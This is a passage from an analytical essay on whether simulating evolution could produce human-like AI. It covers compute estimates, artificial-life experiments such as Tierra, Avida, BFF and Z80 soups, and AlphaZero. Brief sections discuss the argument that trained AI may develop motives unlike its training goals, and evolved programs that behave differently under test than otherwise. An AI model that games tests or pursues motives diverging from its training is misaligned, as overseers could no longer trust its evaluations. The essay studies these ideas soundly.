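This ratio depends on the number of hard steps, not on how difficult they are. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left by recent estimates, so humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through its habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that succeeded would have done so at least this early. With 20 steps, about 1% would have. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think there were probably fewer than eight.

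Successful planets would also have their hard steps spread roughly evenly over time. Suppose there were seven, and the last was human intelligence itself. The chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about

6 × 6 million ÷ 4.5 billion ≈ 0.8%.

So the model makes it very unlikely that a series of extraordinary accidents turned an ape's brain into a human one. It does allow for one such accident, however improbable. Carter's short list of hard steps contained the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If he was right about the brain, the feature of the human brain's architecture that engineers are missing could be one that evolution would almost never produce again.

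*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is why scientists usually suspect it was improbable, but other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have occupied the available niche and kept others out. Our ancestors, for example, might have driven similarly intelligent relatives to extinction.

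They offer another explanation of why humans appeared so late. People can't live permanently where oxygen is below roughly 53 to 59% of its present level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years. For 91% of Earth's history, humans could not have survived, even if they were otherwise easy to evolve. Carter treated the environment as fixed and saw no reason for a delay, but the slow build-up of oxygen provides one.

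Mills and colleagues argue that the five events could have been likely, but they don't show that the events were likely, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, intelligence would be easier to evolve artificially than that model suggests, because a programmer doesn't have to wait for oxygen and could skip any delay that came from chemistry.

### Counting evolution's computation

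Even if evolution did not need luck to produce human minds, repeating it might take more computation than is feasible. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Shulman and Bostrom start by estimating the number of neurons alive at any time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), they would have 10²⁴ in total. Other animals might raise this to 10²⁵. Prehistoric humans hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than 10⁷ of them with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, which makes fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

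Simulating one neuron for a second might take as little as 1 FLOP in a very abstract model, 1,000 in a simple one or 10¹⁰ in a highly detailed one. Squeezing a billion years of evolution into a one-year run also means going 10⁹ times faster than life. The required speeds are

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOP per second at the low end, and

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second at the high end.

Shulman and Bostrom give the low end as 10³¹ FLOP per second, which doesn't follow from their inputs and is probably a slip. It also conflicts with their remark that another century of progress in computer hardware would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and at the rate of progress they cite, a century would multiply this by 10¹⁵, which is enough to reach 10³¹. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year of computing at the corrected speeds would total between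 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons to guess how much computation training such a system might take, with evolution as the upper limit. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), she assumed that animals with neurons have existed for about a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She also assumed that an average of 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, and that a typical one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 10⁴ FLOP per second.

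10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a passage in which Cotra compares the brains of all animals with those of everyone alive today. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, not far below the 10²⁵ she assigns to all animals at an average moment in evolution. But large human populations are so recent that they add almost nothing to the total computation over a billion years.

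*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces a calculation by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, who counted the copying of DNA instead. About 10³¹ cells, mostly bacteria, have around 10⁶ base pairs each, or 10³⁷ in total. If cells copy themselves about every 10⁶ seconds, there have been 10¹¹ rounds of copying in 3 billion years, which gives 10⁴⁸ operations. Including the production of RNA and proteins raises the figure to around 10⁵⁰.

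| Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Activity of 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects | Bodies, environments, evolution before neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| Cotra | Activity of 10²¹ nervous systems, mostly worm-sized | Bodies, environments, evolution before neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Mahoney | Copying and use of DNA, mostly in bacteria | Brain activity, environments | 10⁵⁰ operations |

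None of these totals measures how much search it takes to find intelligence. Most of the activity they include took place in creatures that were not our ancestors, and much natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites. Engineers could skip a lot of this. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which. If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, rerunning evolution would take less computation than training a current language model, but with 5 it would still be far from feasible.

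Artificial evolution has often been very inefficient. Yampolskiy describes a system that needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and about 6 million for one that prints "I love all humans". In 2018 he knew of no program evolved from scratch, without human help, that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. Newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolve useful programs, but a language model proposes the changes, so these systems start with a great deal of human knowledge.

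### The cost of an environment

Animals evolved in the real world, but a computer would have to simulate everything that its creatures sense and act on. Sempere suggests the video game *Minecraft* as one possible standard for a simple world. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that a computer suitable for the game, running at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a billion years. A computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would use 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and both amounts are negligible next to 10⁴¹.

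However, a single copy of *Minecraft* could not give 10²¹ worms separate things to see and touch. If each worm needed surroundings that cost as much as one copy, the total would be

5 × 10¹¹ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP,

or 50 million times the cost of all the brains in Cotra's estimate. At the extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt report a blogger's estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom. This assumes only one operation per atom per second, which they consider much too low.

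The forecaster Ege Erdil avoided choosing a level of detail for the simulation by basing an estimate on energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the Sun, enough to erase 10⁴⁷ bits at the temperature of outer space. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because the Earth is warmer, living things are far less efficient than the limit and most sunlight has no effect on evolution. This gave 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain instead of Landauer's limit and got 6 × 10⁴⁰, close to Cotra's figure. Neither number is an upper limit on the computation a simulation would need, because simulating a process can take much more energy than the process itself.

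Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world has to be realistic. They think an artificial one, built to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving, would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible for human-level capability, but it gives up part of what made the argument attractive, because engineers would have to know which parts of nature they could leave out to save computation. Biologists still disagree about which pressures enlarged the human brain, and engineers who know less about those pressures would have to simulate more of the world.

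### How far away 10⁴¹ FLOP is

Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is larger by a factor of

10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴.

If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, which is close to their recent pace, they would close this 2 × 10¹⁴-fold gap in about 20 years. At threefold growth it would take 30. Models released since Grok 4 may have used more computation, but even a run ten times as large would shorten the wait by less than a year and a half at fivefold growth. The wait would be longer if the simulated evolution were less lucky than evolution on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's view that correcting for this observation selection effect adds at most six orders of magnitude, or about nine years at fivefold growth. He also argues that no correction is necessary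 if all the relevant abilities developed in the last 10 million years, because such a short period probably contains no hard step.

Growth is unlikely to continue at this rate for 20 years. Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25,000 years. Chips would have to become many thousands of times more efficient before anyone could attempt a run of this size on Earth, and the run would still not include a simulation of the environment.

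### Whether engineers need to repeat evolution

Few people plan to rerun evolution. The usual reply to these estimates is that engineers can do the design work themselves. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, thinks researchers rely too much on engineering design. He argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution, which lasted around a billion times as long as the few years a child takes to become intelligent, while most AI research studies only the learning. He describes a range of starting points, from worlds in which even self-copying has to emerge to ordinary machine learning, in which people design nearly everything. Starting with fewer assumptions lowers the risk of building in a wrong one but takes more computation. Hannun suggests starting from something like the first large multicellular organisms, which already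 had the basic machinery of evolution and were still fairly simple.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes expects engineers to start much later. He compares the genome to the code of a machine-learning program, and a person's lifetime of learning to one training run. In this comparison, the engineers who write the learning algorithm take the place of evolution. They may let a computer search for a few settings, but they don't need a blind search for the whole design.

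The numbers change completely on this view. With Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain, the first 30 years of life (about 10⁹ seconds) take

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. If Byrnes's comparison is right, a shortage of computation no longer explains why machines lack human-like minds. An automated search over designs still looks unattractive, because testing a million candidates for a human lifetime each would take 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than a single training run today.

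Byrnes's reply answers the objection that repeating evolution would take too much computation, but it doesn't show that engineers can build a human-like mind without understanding the brain. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is for a human brain that starts with everything evolution put into the genome. Engineers have to supply an equivalent, and if only a brain-like algorithm would work, they first have to work out the brain's algorithm. Training at scale avoids this difficulty only if other algorithms can reach the same result, perhaps with more data and computation.

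Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), don't think that AI has to repeat evolution to become highly capable. They use evolution as evidence about the motives an AI might develop. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet food and sex for their own sake, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mismatch between what an AI is trained to do and the motives it ends up with. Evolution could influence a brain only through a small genome, which limited it to fairly simple drives and a way of learning. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so it doesn't have this bottleneck. They therefore expect motives unlike human ones, even in a system with human-level capability.

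If they are right, the strong reading would be wrong about capability but right about likeness to humans. The missing bottleneck is a difference between the two processes that makes it risky to assume similar rewards will produce similar motives, but we can't infer from it what the motives will be. Language models also learn from text in which people constantly express human motives, and evolution had no counterpart to this.

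Quintin Pope rejects evolution as evidence here because he thinks learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for gradient descent. Evolution shaped people's behaviour only indirectly, through a learning process and built-in rewards. In his view, a modern person loves ice cream because they grew up with it and found it rewarding, not because an ancient mind went wrong in a new environment. Gradient descent, like learning within a lifetime, acts on the system that produces the behaviour, in small and frequent steps, so Pope sees no reason to expect the gap between evolution's "goal" and human desires to reappear in AI.

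He treats the sudden rise of human abilities the same way. Once humans could pass on much of what they learned instead of losing it at death, their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. Engineers already keep what a network has learned and build on it, so he thinks AI can't make a similar jump by starting to preserve what it learns.

Pope's comparison is closer to how training works, but it leaves out that a network usually begins with random parameters and lacks much of what evolution gives a newborn's brain. Training has to make up for whatever is missing. Pretraining on human text might do part of evolution's work as well as that of a childhood, which would help explain why a language model needs far more data than a child. Nobody knows how much of evolution's work training has to redo. The compute required could be as low as 10²⁴ FLOP if it is almost none, or approach 10⁴¹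 FLOP if it is almost all.

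## Experiments with self-replicating programs

Researchers have run small artificial evolutions since 1953, though nobody has enough computation to rerun natural evolution. That year, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used one of the first electronic computers, in Princeton, to fill a row of 512 memory cells with numbers that copied themselves into other cells by simple rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how some numbers formed groups that reproduced only as a whole, and how parasites appeared that could reproduce only next to a host. In a later experiment, groups competing for the same cells played a simple board game, and the winner got to copy itself. Their play improved over time.

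Later experiments mostly use programs instead of numbers. A self-replicator is a program or organism that causes copies of itself to be made, and a population of them can evolve without an outside procedure choosing which ones to copy. These experiments are the most direct test of what selection can produce when nobody designs the result.

### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer for self-replicating programs. Tom Ray, an ecologist, wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and only copied itself. He put it in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. The simulated computer ran each program for a short time in turn and occasionally made errors, so some copies differed from the original. Programs competed for processor time, which Ray compared to energy, and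 for memory, which he compared to living space.

Parasites soon evolved. These were shorter programs that had lost much of the copying code and ran a neighbour's code instead, which was possible because programs in Tierra could read each other's memory, though not write to it. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that hosts immune to the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved, which used the parasites to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. Some later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited them. In separate tests, evolution made the copying procedure up to 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours.

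The selection pressures for parasitism and immunity came from the other programs, not from a reward that Ray had programmed. But he had designed the programming language carefully, because almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. He used only 32 instructions and let a program jump to the nearest matching pattern of code instead of a numbered address. The instruction set affects what can develop, as the architecture of a learning system does.

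Ray wanted to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period over 500 million years ago when most major animal groups appeared. He said Tierra already showed open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms, but admitted that it was still "far short of the Cambrian explosion". Everything that evolved in Tierra was a way of copying, exploiting other programs' copying, or resisting exploitation.

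### Avida and the importance of intermediate rewards

The physicist Christoph Adami considered Tierra a proof of concept. According to *Digital Evolution*, a magazine feature, he wanted a system for controlled experiments, like the bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski studies. He built Avida, in which programs can get extra processor time by doing calculations. The clearest test of selection pressure used Avida. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how a difficult calculation could evolve.

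The calculation, called EQU (for "equals"), compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the shorter strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The only logical operation in Avida's instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs:

- NAND of 1100 and 1010 gives 0111;
- NAND of 1100 and 0111 gives 1011;
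- NAND of 1010 and 0111 gives 1101;
- NAND of 1011 and 1101 gives 0110;
- NAND of 0110 with itself gives 1001.

A program must also read the inputs, keep the intermediate results in the right places and output the answer. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 were for copying and 35 did nothing. Copying a program of this length caused an average of 0.225 mutations. Each new copy replaced either its parent or a program in a neighbouring cell, which kept the population size constant. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

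Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions, including EQU. A function that needs at least *n* NANDs multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, and the nine values of *n* add up to 25, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

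The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Six or seven of the eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

EQU earned the same reward in every case. The populations rewarded only for EQU produced more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all the rewards. They failed to evolve EQU because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which it could develop.

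In one of the successful populations, EQU appeared after 111 steps of genetic change from the ancestor. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and it also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that had EQU, EQU disappeared.

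Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that builds on simpler, useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but the objection matters more to an engineer who hopes to evolve a mind. The people who chose the rewards in Avida knew which simpler functions might lead to EQU, but nobody has a comparable list of simpler functions that might lead to human reasoning.

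The 360 populations in the middle row covered every way of leaving out one or two of the simpler rewards. EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no single intermediate step was essential. If the same is true of minds, an engineer may not have to match the selection pressures of human evolution closely.

### Self-replicators from random bytes

Both Ray and Lenski's group started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-replicators would appear without such a starting program. They used BFF, an extended version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Its ten commands move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. Each command is a single byte, and the other 246 possible bytes do nothing.

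The experiment works as follows:

1. The computer fills 131,072 strings with 64 random bytes each.
2. It pairs the strings at random and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined string as a program, up to a fixed limit. The program and its data share the same memory, so the program can rewrite any part of either string.
4. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the population, which the researchers call the soup.
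5. It changes a small proportion of bytes at random and repeats the process from step 2. Each repetition is an epoch.

No rule scores the strings or favours any of them. But if a string *S* copies itself over whatever string *F* follows it, the result is

*S* + *F* → *S* + *S*

and each copy can do the same to its next partner.

Checking every string for this ability was too slow, so the researchers looked for a sudden change in the whole soup. They measured high-order entropy, which is the information per byte calculated from how often each byte value occurs, minus the size per byte after compression. Random bytes have 8 bits of information each and cannot be compressed, so they score 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup instead consists of copies of one string with 64 different bytes, the byte frequencies give log₂ 64 = 6 bits per byte, but a compressor needs to store the string only once, so the score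 is close to 6. A sudden rise therefore suggests that a self-replicator has taken over.

This happened within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers put one working self-replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Only 3 of the original 1,000 runs changed that early, so the change was rarely due to a self-replicator that was present from the start. Random mutation was not necessary, since about half the runs changed with no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings. The researchers concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because the programs keep rewriting themselves and each other.

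The choice of language made a large difference. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run changed within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no self-replicator appeared, even though the language can express any computation. When the researchers added a hand-written self-replicator, it quickly took over. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes, but none appeared there either.

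### A simpler explanation

Some of the same researchers later revised their explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could recognise an individual self-replicator in BFF, which let them separate its first appearance from its spread. They compared BFF with a procedure that generates random strings and tests each one.

| How the strings arise | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
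|---|---|
| Pairing and running programs (BFF) | 5 million |
| At random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| At random, with the byte frequencies that BFF runs produce | 1.7 million |
| At random, half of the bytes being commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful byte value added to the commands | 94,000 |

The helpful value is 64, which makes it easier for the two pointers to start exactly one string apart. With it, random sampling needs about 50 times fewer strings than BFF. (The paper's "roughly 25 times" seems to count interactions, each of which produces two strings to test.)

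Running the programs is a better way to find self-replicators than sampling all bytes equally, but worse than sampling from a well-chosen mixture. The comparison is slightly biased towards random sampling, because the researchers chose the best mixtures with some knowledge of what a self-replicator needs. It still shows that interaction between programs isn't an unusually powerful search method. Self-replicators appear because they are short and fairly common among the possible strings. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-replicating programs by random search in the language Lisp.

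Interaction is necessary for the next stage, in which a self-replicator takes over the soup. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-replicators arise by joining smaller pieces of copied code into larger ones, as biology might suggest. When they blocked all but the simplest combinations, self-replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly, but no longer took over. We can therefore learn little about how evolution builds complicated things from the first appearance of a self-replicator in BFF.

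### Self-replication and arithmetic

Self-replicating programs are not selected for solving problems unless solving them helps the programs spread. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which it did. The experiment used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The programs were divided among 32 separate areas, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or cubic function of a number *x*. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, so programs have to multiply by repeated addition.

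In each epoch, the system tested every program on three values of *x* between 0 and 15. A program that failed had a 30% chance of being allowed to interact with another. For a program that passed, the chance was

1 − 0.3 × *k* / 512

where *k* is the average number of steps it took, up to a limit of 512. A program that took 100 steps had a 94% chance, and even the slowest successful one had 70%. The formula acts as an energy cost, because slower calculation means fewer chances to reproduce. Passing the test did not copy the program, which still needed its own code for that.

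Self-replication and the ability to solve arithmetic problems both evolved from random bytes, and each affected the other. The first successful self-replicators used all 32 of their bytes for instructions that copied two bytes at a time. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell, because these programs had no room for arithmetic. Later programs used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. Copying then took only a few bytes, and the number of solved problems rose again. The switch to block copying also happened without the arithmetic problems, but more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction, a different compact method evolved.

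The energy cost led to programs that stopped as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and in an interaction. One memory register held *x* during the test and always zero during an interaction. These programs stopped early only when the register was not zero, which saved energy in the test without preventing them from copying themselves later.

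Solving the harder problems depended on contact between niches. Normally a program's partner came from its own neighbourhood 95% of the time and from anywhere in the population otherwise. When the researchers cut off this exchange, programs solved nothing harder than linear functions. The researchers also gave each problem its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche. These separate populations solved at most 15 of the 32 problems, and partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. When the niches were connected, programs that solved an easy problem could spread to a harder one and adapt there.

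In a control experiment, the system copied programs automatically and exactly, so all 32 bytes were free for arithmetic. This version solved more of the harder problems. Evolved self-replication led to the same solutions by more varied routes, but engineers who only want capable programs would do better to build copying into the system.

### Cooperation on an energy budget

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a limited supply of energy to run on. Each of their 16,384 random Z80 programs received 24 units of energy per epoch and used one unit for every instruction it executed. Two paired programs ran at the same time in shared memory, and the one with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. Programs could also use an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it.

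Suppose copying uses 11 units, as it would for the shortest self-replicator the researchers could write, and each theft takes 10 from the victim. If neither program steals, each gains 24 − 11 = 13 units. A program that steals from one that does not gains 21, and its victim gains 3. If both steal, each gains 11. In a single encounter, a program always gains more by stealing, but both gain less if both steal than if neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

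Self-replicators evolved and rarely used STEAL, even when the system chose partners at random and programs had no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the fact that copying needs energy. Thieves drain the shared energy supply, run more slowly and may fail to finish a copy, while other programs save energy from one epoch to the next. Waste alone does not explain why stealing was rare, because the share of thieves stayed at around 20% whether a theft wasted 75% of the energy or only 5%. In a simpler model, thieves won if the energy from an encounter immediately decided who reproduced, but lost if the energy saved beforehand decided it.

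In another version, programs earned energy by adding numbers. A program could work alone, adding its own two numbers, or solve a joint sum, adding one of them to its partner's. Two programs that both solved the joint sum earned more than two that worked alone, but a program could earn the most by working alone after its partner had solved the joint sum. The populations mostly came to solve the joint sum, and did so more often when programs interacted only with neighbours.

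"Cooperation" here means only that a program doesn't use STEAL, although it still reproduces by overwriting its partner. The experiment helps explain how restraint can evolve, which is also a question about human social life, but these programs don't have to recognise a partner or remember what it did.

### How this compares with animal learning

The most complicated abilities in these experiments are logical operations on two strings, polynomials of one variable and simple sums. Some Avida programs have come closer to animal behaviour. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes programs that evolved a way to count their steps, much as desert ants do to find their way home. The researchers called this "a complete surprise". They left making the counting flexible to future experiments.

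Self-replicating programs have also evolved to learn within their lifetimes in at least one case. In 2020, a group that included Adami and Charles Ofria reported that Avida programs had evolved associative learning. The programs followed trails of food on which certain signals marked the turns, and they learned what the signals meant as they went along. Their behaviour was therefore not fixed, but they learned only one kind of association in one kind of task. No experiment with self-replicating programs appears to have come near a rat's ability to learn new routes, foods and dangers and combine what it knows about them.

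The programs are also extremely small, which leaves them almost no room to store anything they might learn. The final program in Lenski's example had 83 instructions, each chosen from 26 possibilities, so it contained about 390 bits (83 × log₂ 26). A 32-byte program has 256 bits, and the human genome has about 24 million times as many.

Even much greater success might not produce anything human-like. Ray hoped for "radically different life forms" suited to the inside of a computer, and did not try to imitate life on Earth. Parasites that borrow copying code are a good example of such life forms.

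### Why evolution in computers has not gone further

One possible explanation is that the experiments are too small. Lenski's runs executed about 30 instructions per program in each of 100,000 time steps:

3,600 × 30 × 100,000 ≈ 10¹⁰ instructions.

The tests in a run of the 2026 arithmetic experiment took at most

524,288 × 3 × 512 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ instructions.

Cotra's estimate for natural evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is about 10²⁶ times larger, so nobody can rule out that the same methods would produce much more if they ran for long enough. However, more computation did not help where researchers could check. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs but never evolved EQU, and a population 32 times larger did worse on a single polynomial than connected niches did on many.

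These results suggest that poor environments are a more immediate problem. An Avida program that performs all nine functions can improve only by copying itself more efficiently, because nothing else earns a reward. In Barricelli's earlier experiments, according to Ashford and colleagues, the numbers settled down in worlds with one rule throughout, but kept changing for longer when different areas had different rules. Other evolving organisms can also make an environment more demanding. In the Avida experiments described in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, parasites infected hosts by performing the same logic functions as the hosts, which put the hosts under constant pressure to change.

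If this explanation is right, the experiments partly support the strong reading. Selection produced abilities that nobody had written, but only where the environment rewarded suitable intermediate steps, and people supplied those steps. In the arithmetic experiment, the programs found their own route through the niches from easy problems to hard ones. When the researchers turned a common route into a fixed sequence of problems, it worked much better than a sequence simply ordered from easy to hard. But people had chosen the 32 problems, all of them polynomials.

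The remaining possibility is that open-ended evolution depends on principles that nobody has identified. Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like his can express any computation. But evolution isn't likely to find a program just because the language can express it. SUBLEQ can also express any computation, yet not even a self-replicator appeared in it.

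Researchers have suggested several candidates for the missing principle. Barricelli thought that mutation and reproduction were not enough and that separate organisms had to merge into new ones, as the ancestors of complex cells did. Knierim and colleagues believe that biology gains a great deal from recombining genes. They no longer consider program interaction in BFF a good model of this, and they consider finding a better one an open problem. Cicala and colleagues point out that their programs could not grow beyond 32 bytes or work together on a problem.

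These explanations are hard to test separately. A richer environment takes more computation to simulate, and a missing principle might be whatever allows evolving organisms to keep making their own environment richer. If a system had room for much larger programs, varied problems and far more computation, and still stopped producing anything new, that would be strong evidence for a missing principle. The experiments so far are too small and simple to provide such evidence.

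## Agents trained only by reward: AlphaZero and hide-and-seek

Copying errors improve a program slowly, because most of them have no effect or make it worse. Like self-replication, reinforcement learning works without examples of correct behaviour, but it can use gradient descent to adjust millions of parameters at once in a useful direction. It has therefore produced much more capable programs than self-replication has, especially in games, where a computer can keep score and play millions of times.

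### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A neural network takes in a position. It outputs a probability for each move and a value *v*, its prediction of the result.
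2. A tree search improves on this first impression. It runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play to a position that the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the average for every move that led there. Simulations favour moves that the network considers likely, that have gone well so far and that few earlier simulations have tried.
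3. The program chooses a move for whichever side is to play, with a probability equal to the share of simulations that began with that move. It continues in this way to the end of the game, where the result *z* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the result more accurately, and the new network plays the next games.

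The error that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *πₐ* log *pₐ* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *pₐ* is the network's probability for move *a* and *πₐ* is the share of simulations that began with it. The last term discourages very large parameters.

Suppose there are three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search puts 80% of its simulations into the second move and 10% into each of the others. The middle term is about 1.19, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network predicts a value of 0.4 and the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

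The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Training teaches the network to suggest those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and then played 100-game matches against a leading program.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games | Training time |
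|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

Training took only hours because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at the same time. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. But even at each chip's top speed of 92 trillion operations per second, the chess games took at most 1.5 × 10²² operations. That is less than a fiftieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for the first 30 years of a human brain.

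During training, AlphaZero discovered the 12 most common human chess openings and played them often. It also examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, an approach Silver and colleagues call arguably more human-like. But learning to win did not make Leela, an engine of the same type, play as people do.

### What the programmers built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objected that the programmers had built in the rules, the tree search and a convolutional network. He compared AlphaZero and its predecessors with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had a convolutional network but no tree search and was given only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspected that the Atari system would fail at Go and inferred that the Go programs owed part of their strength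 to their extra built-in structure, though he had no experiment to confirm this.

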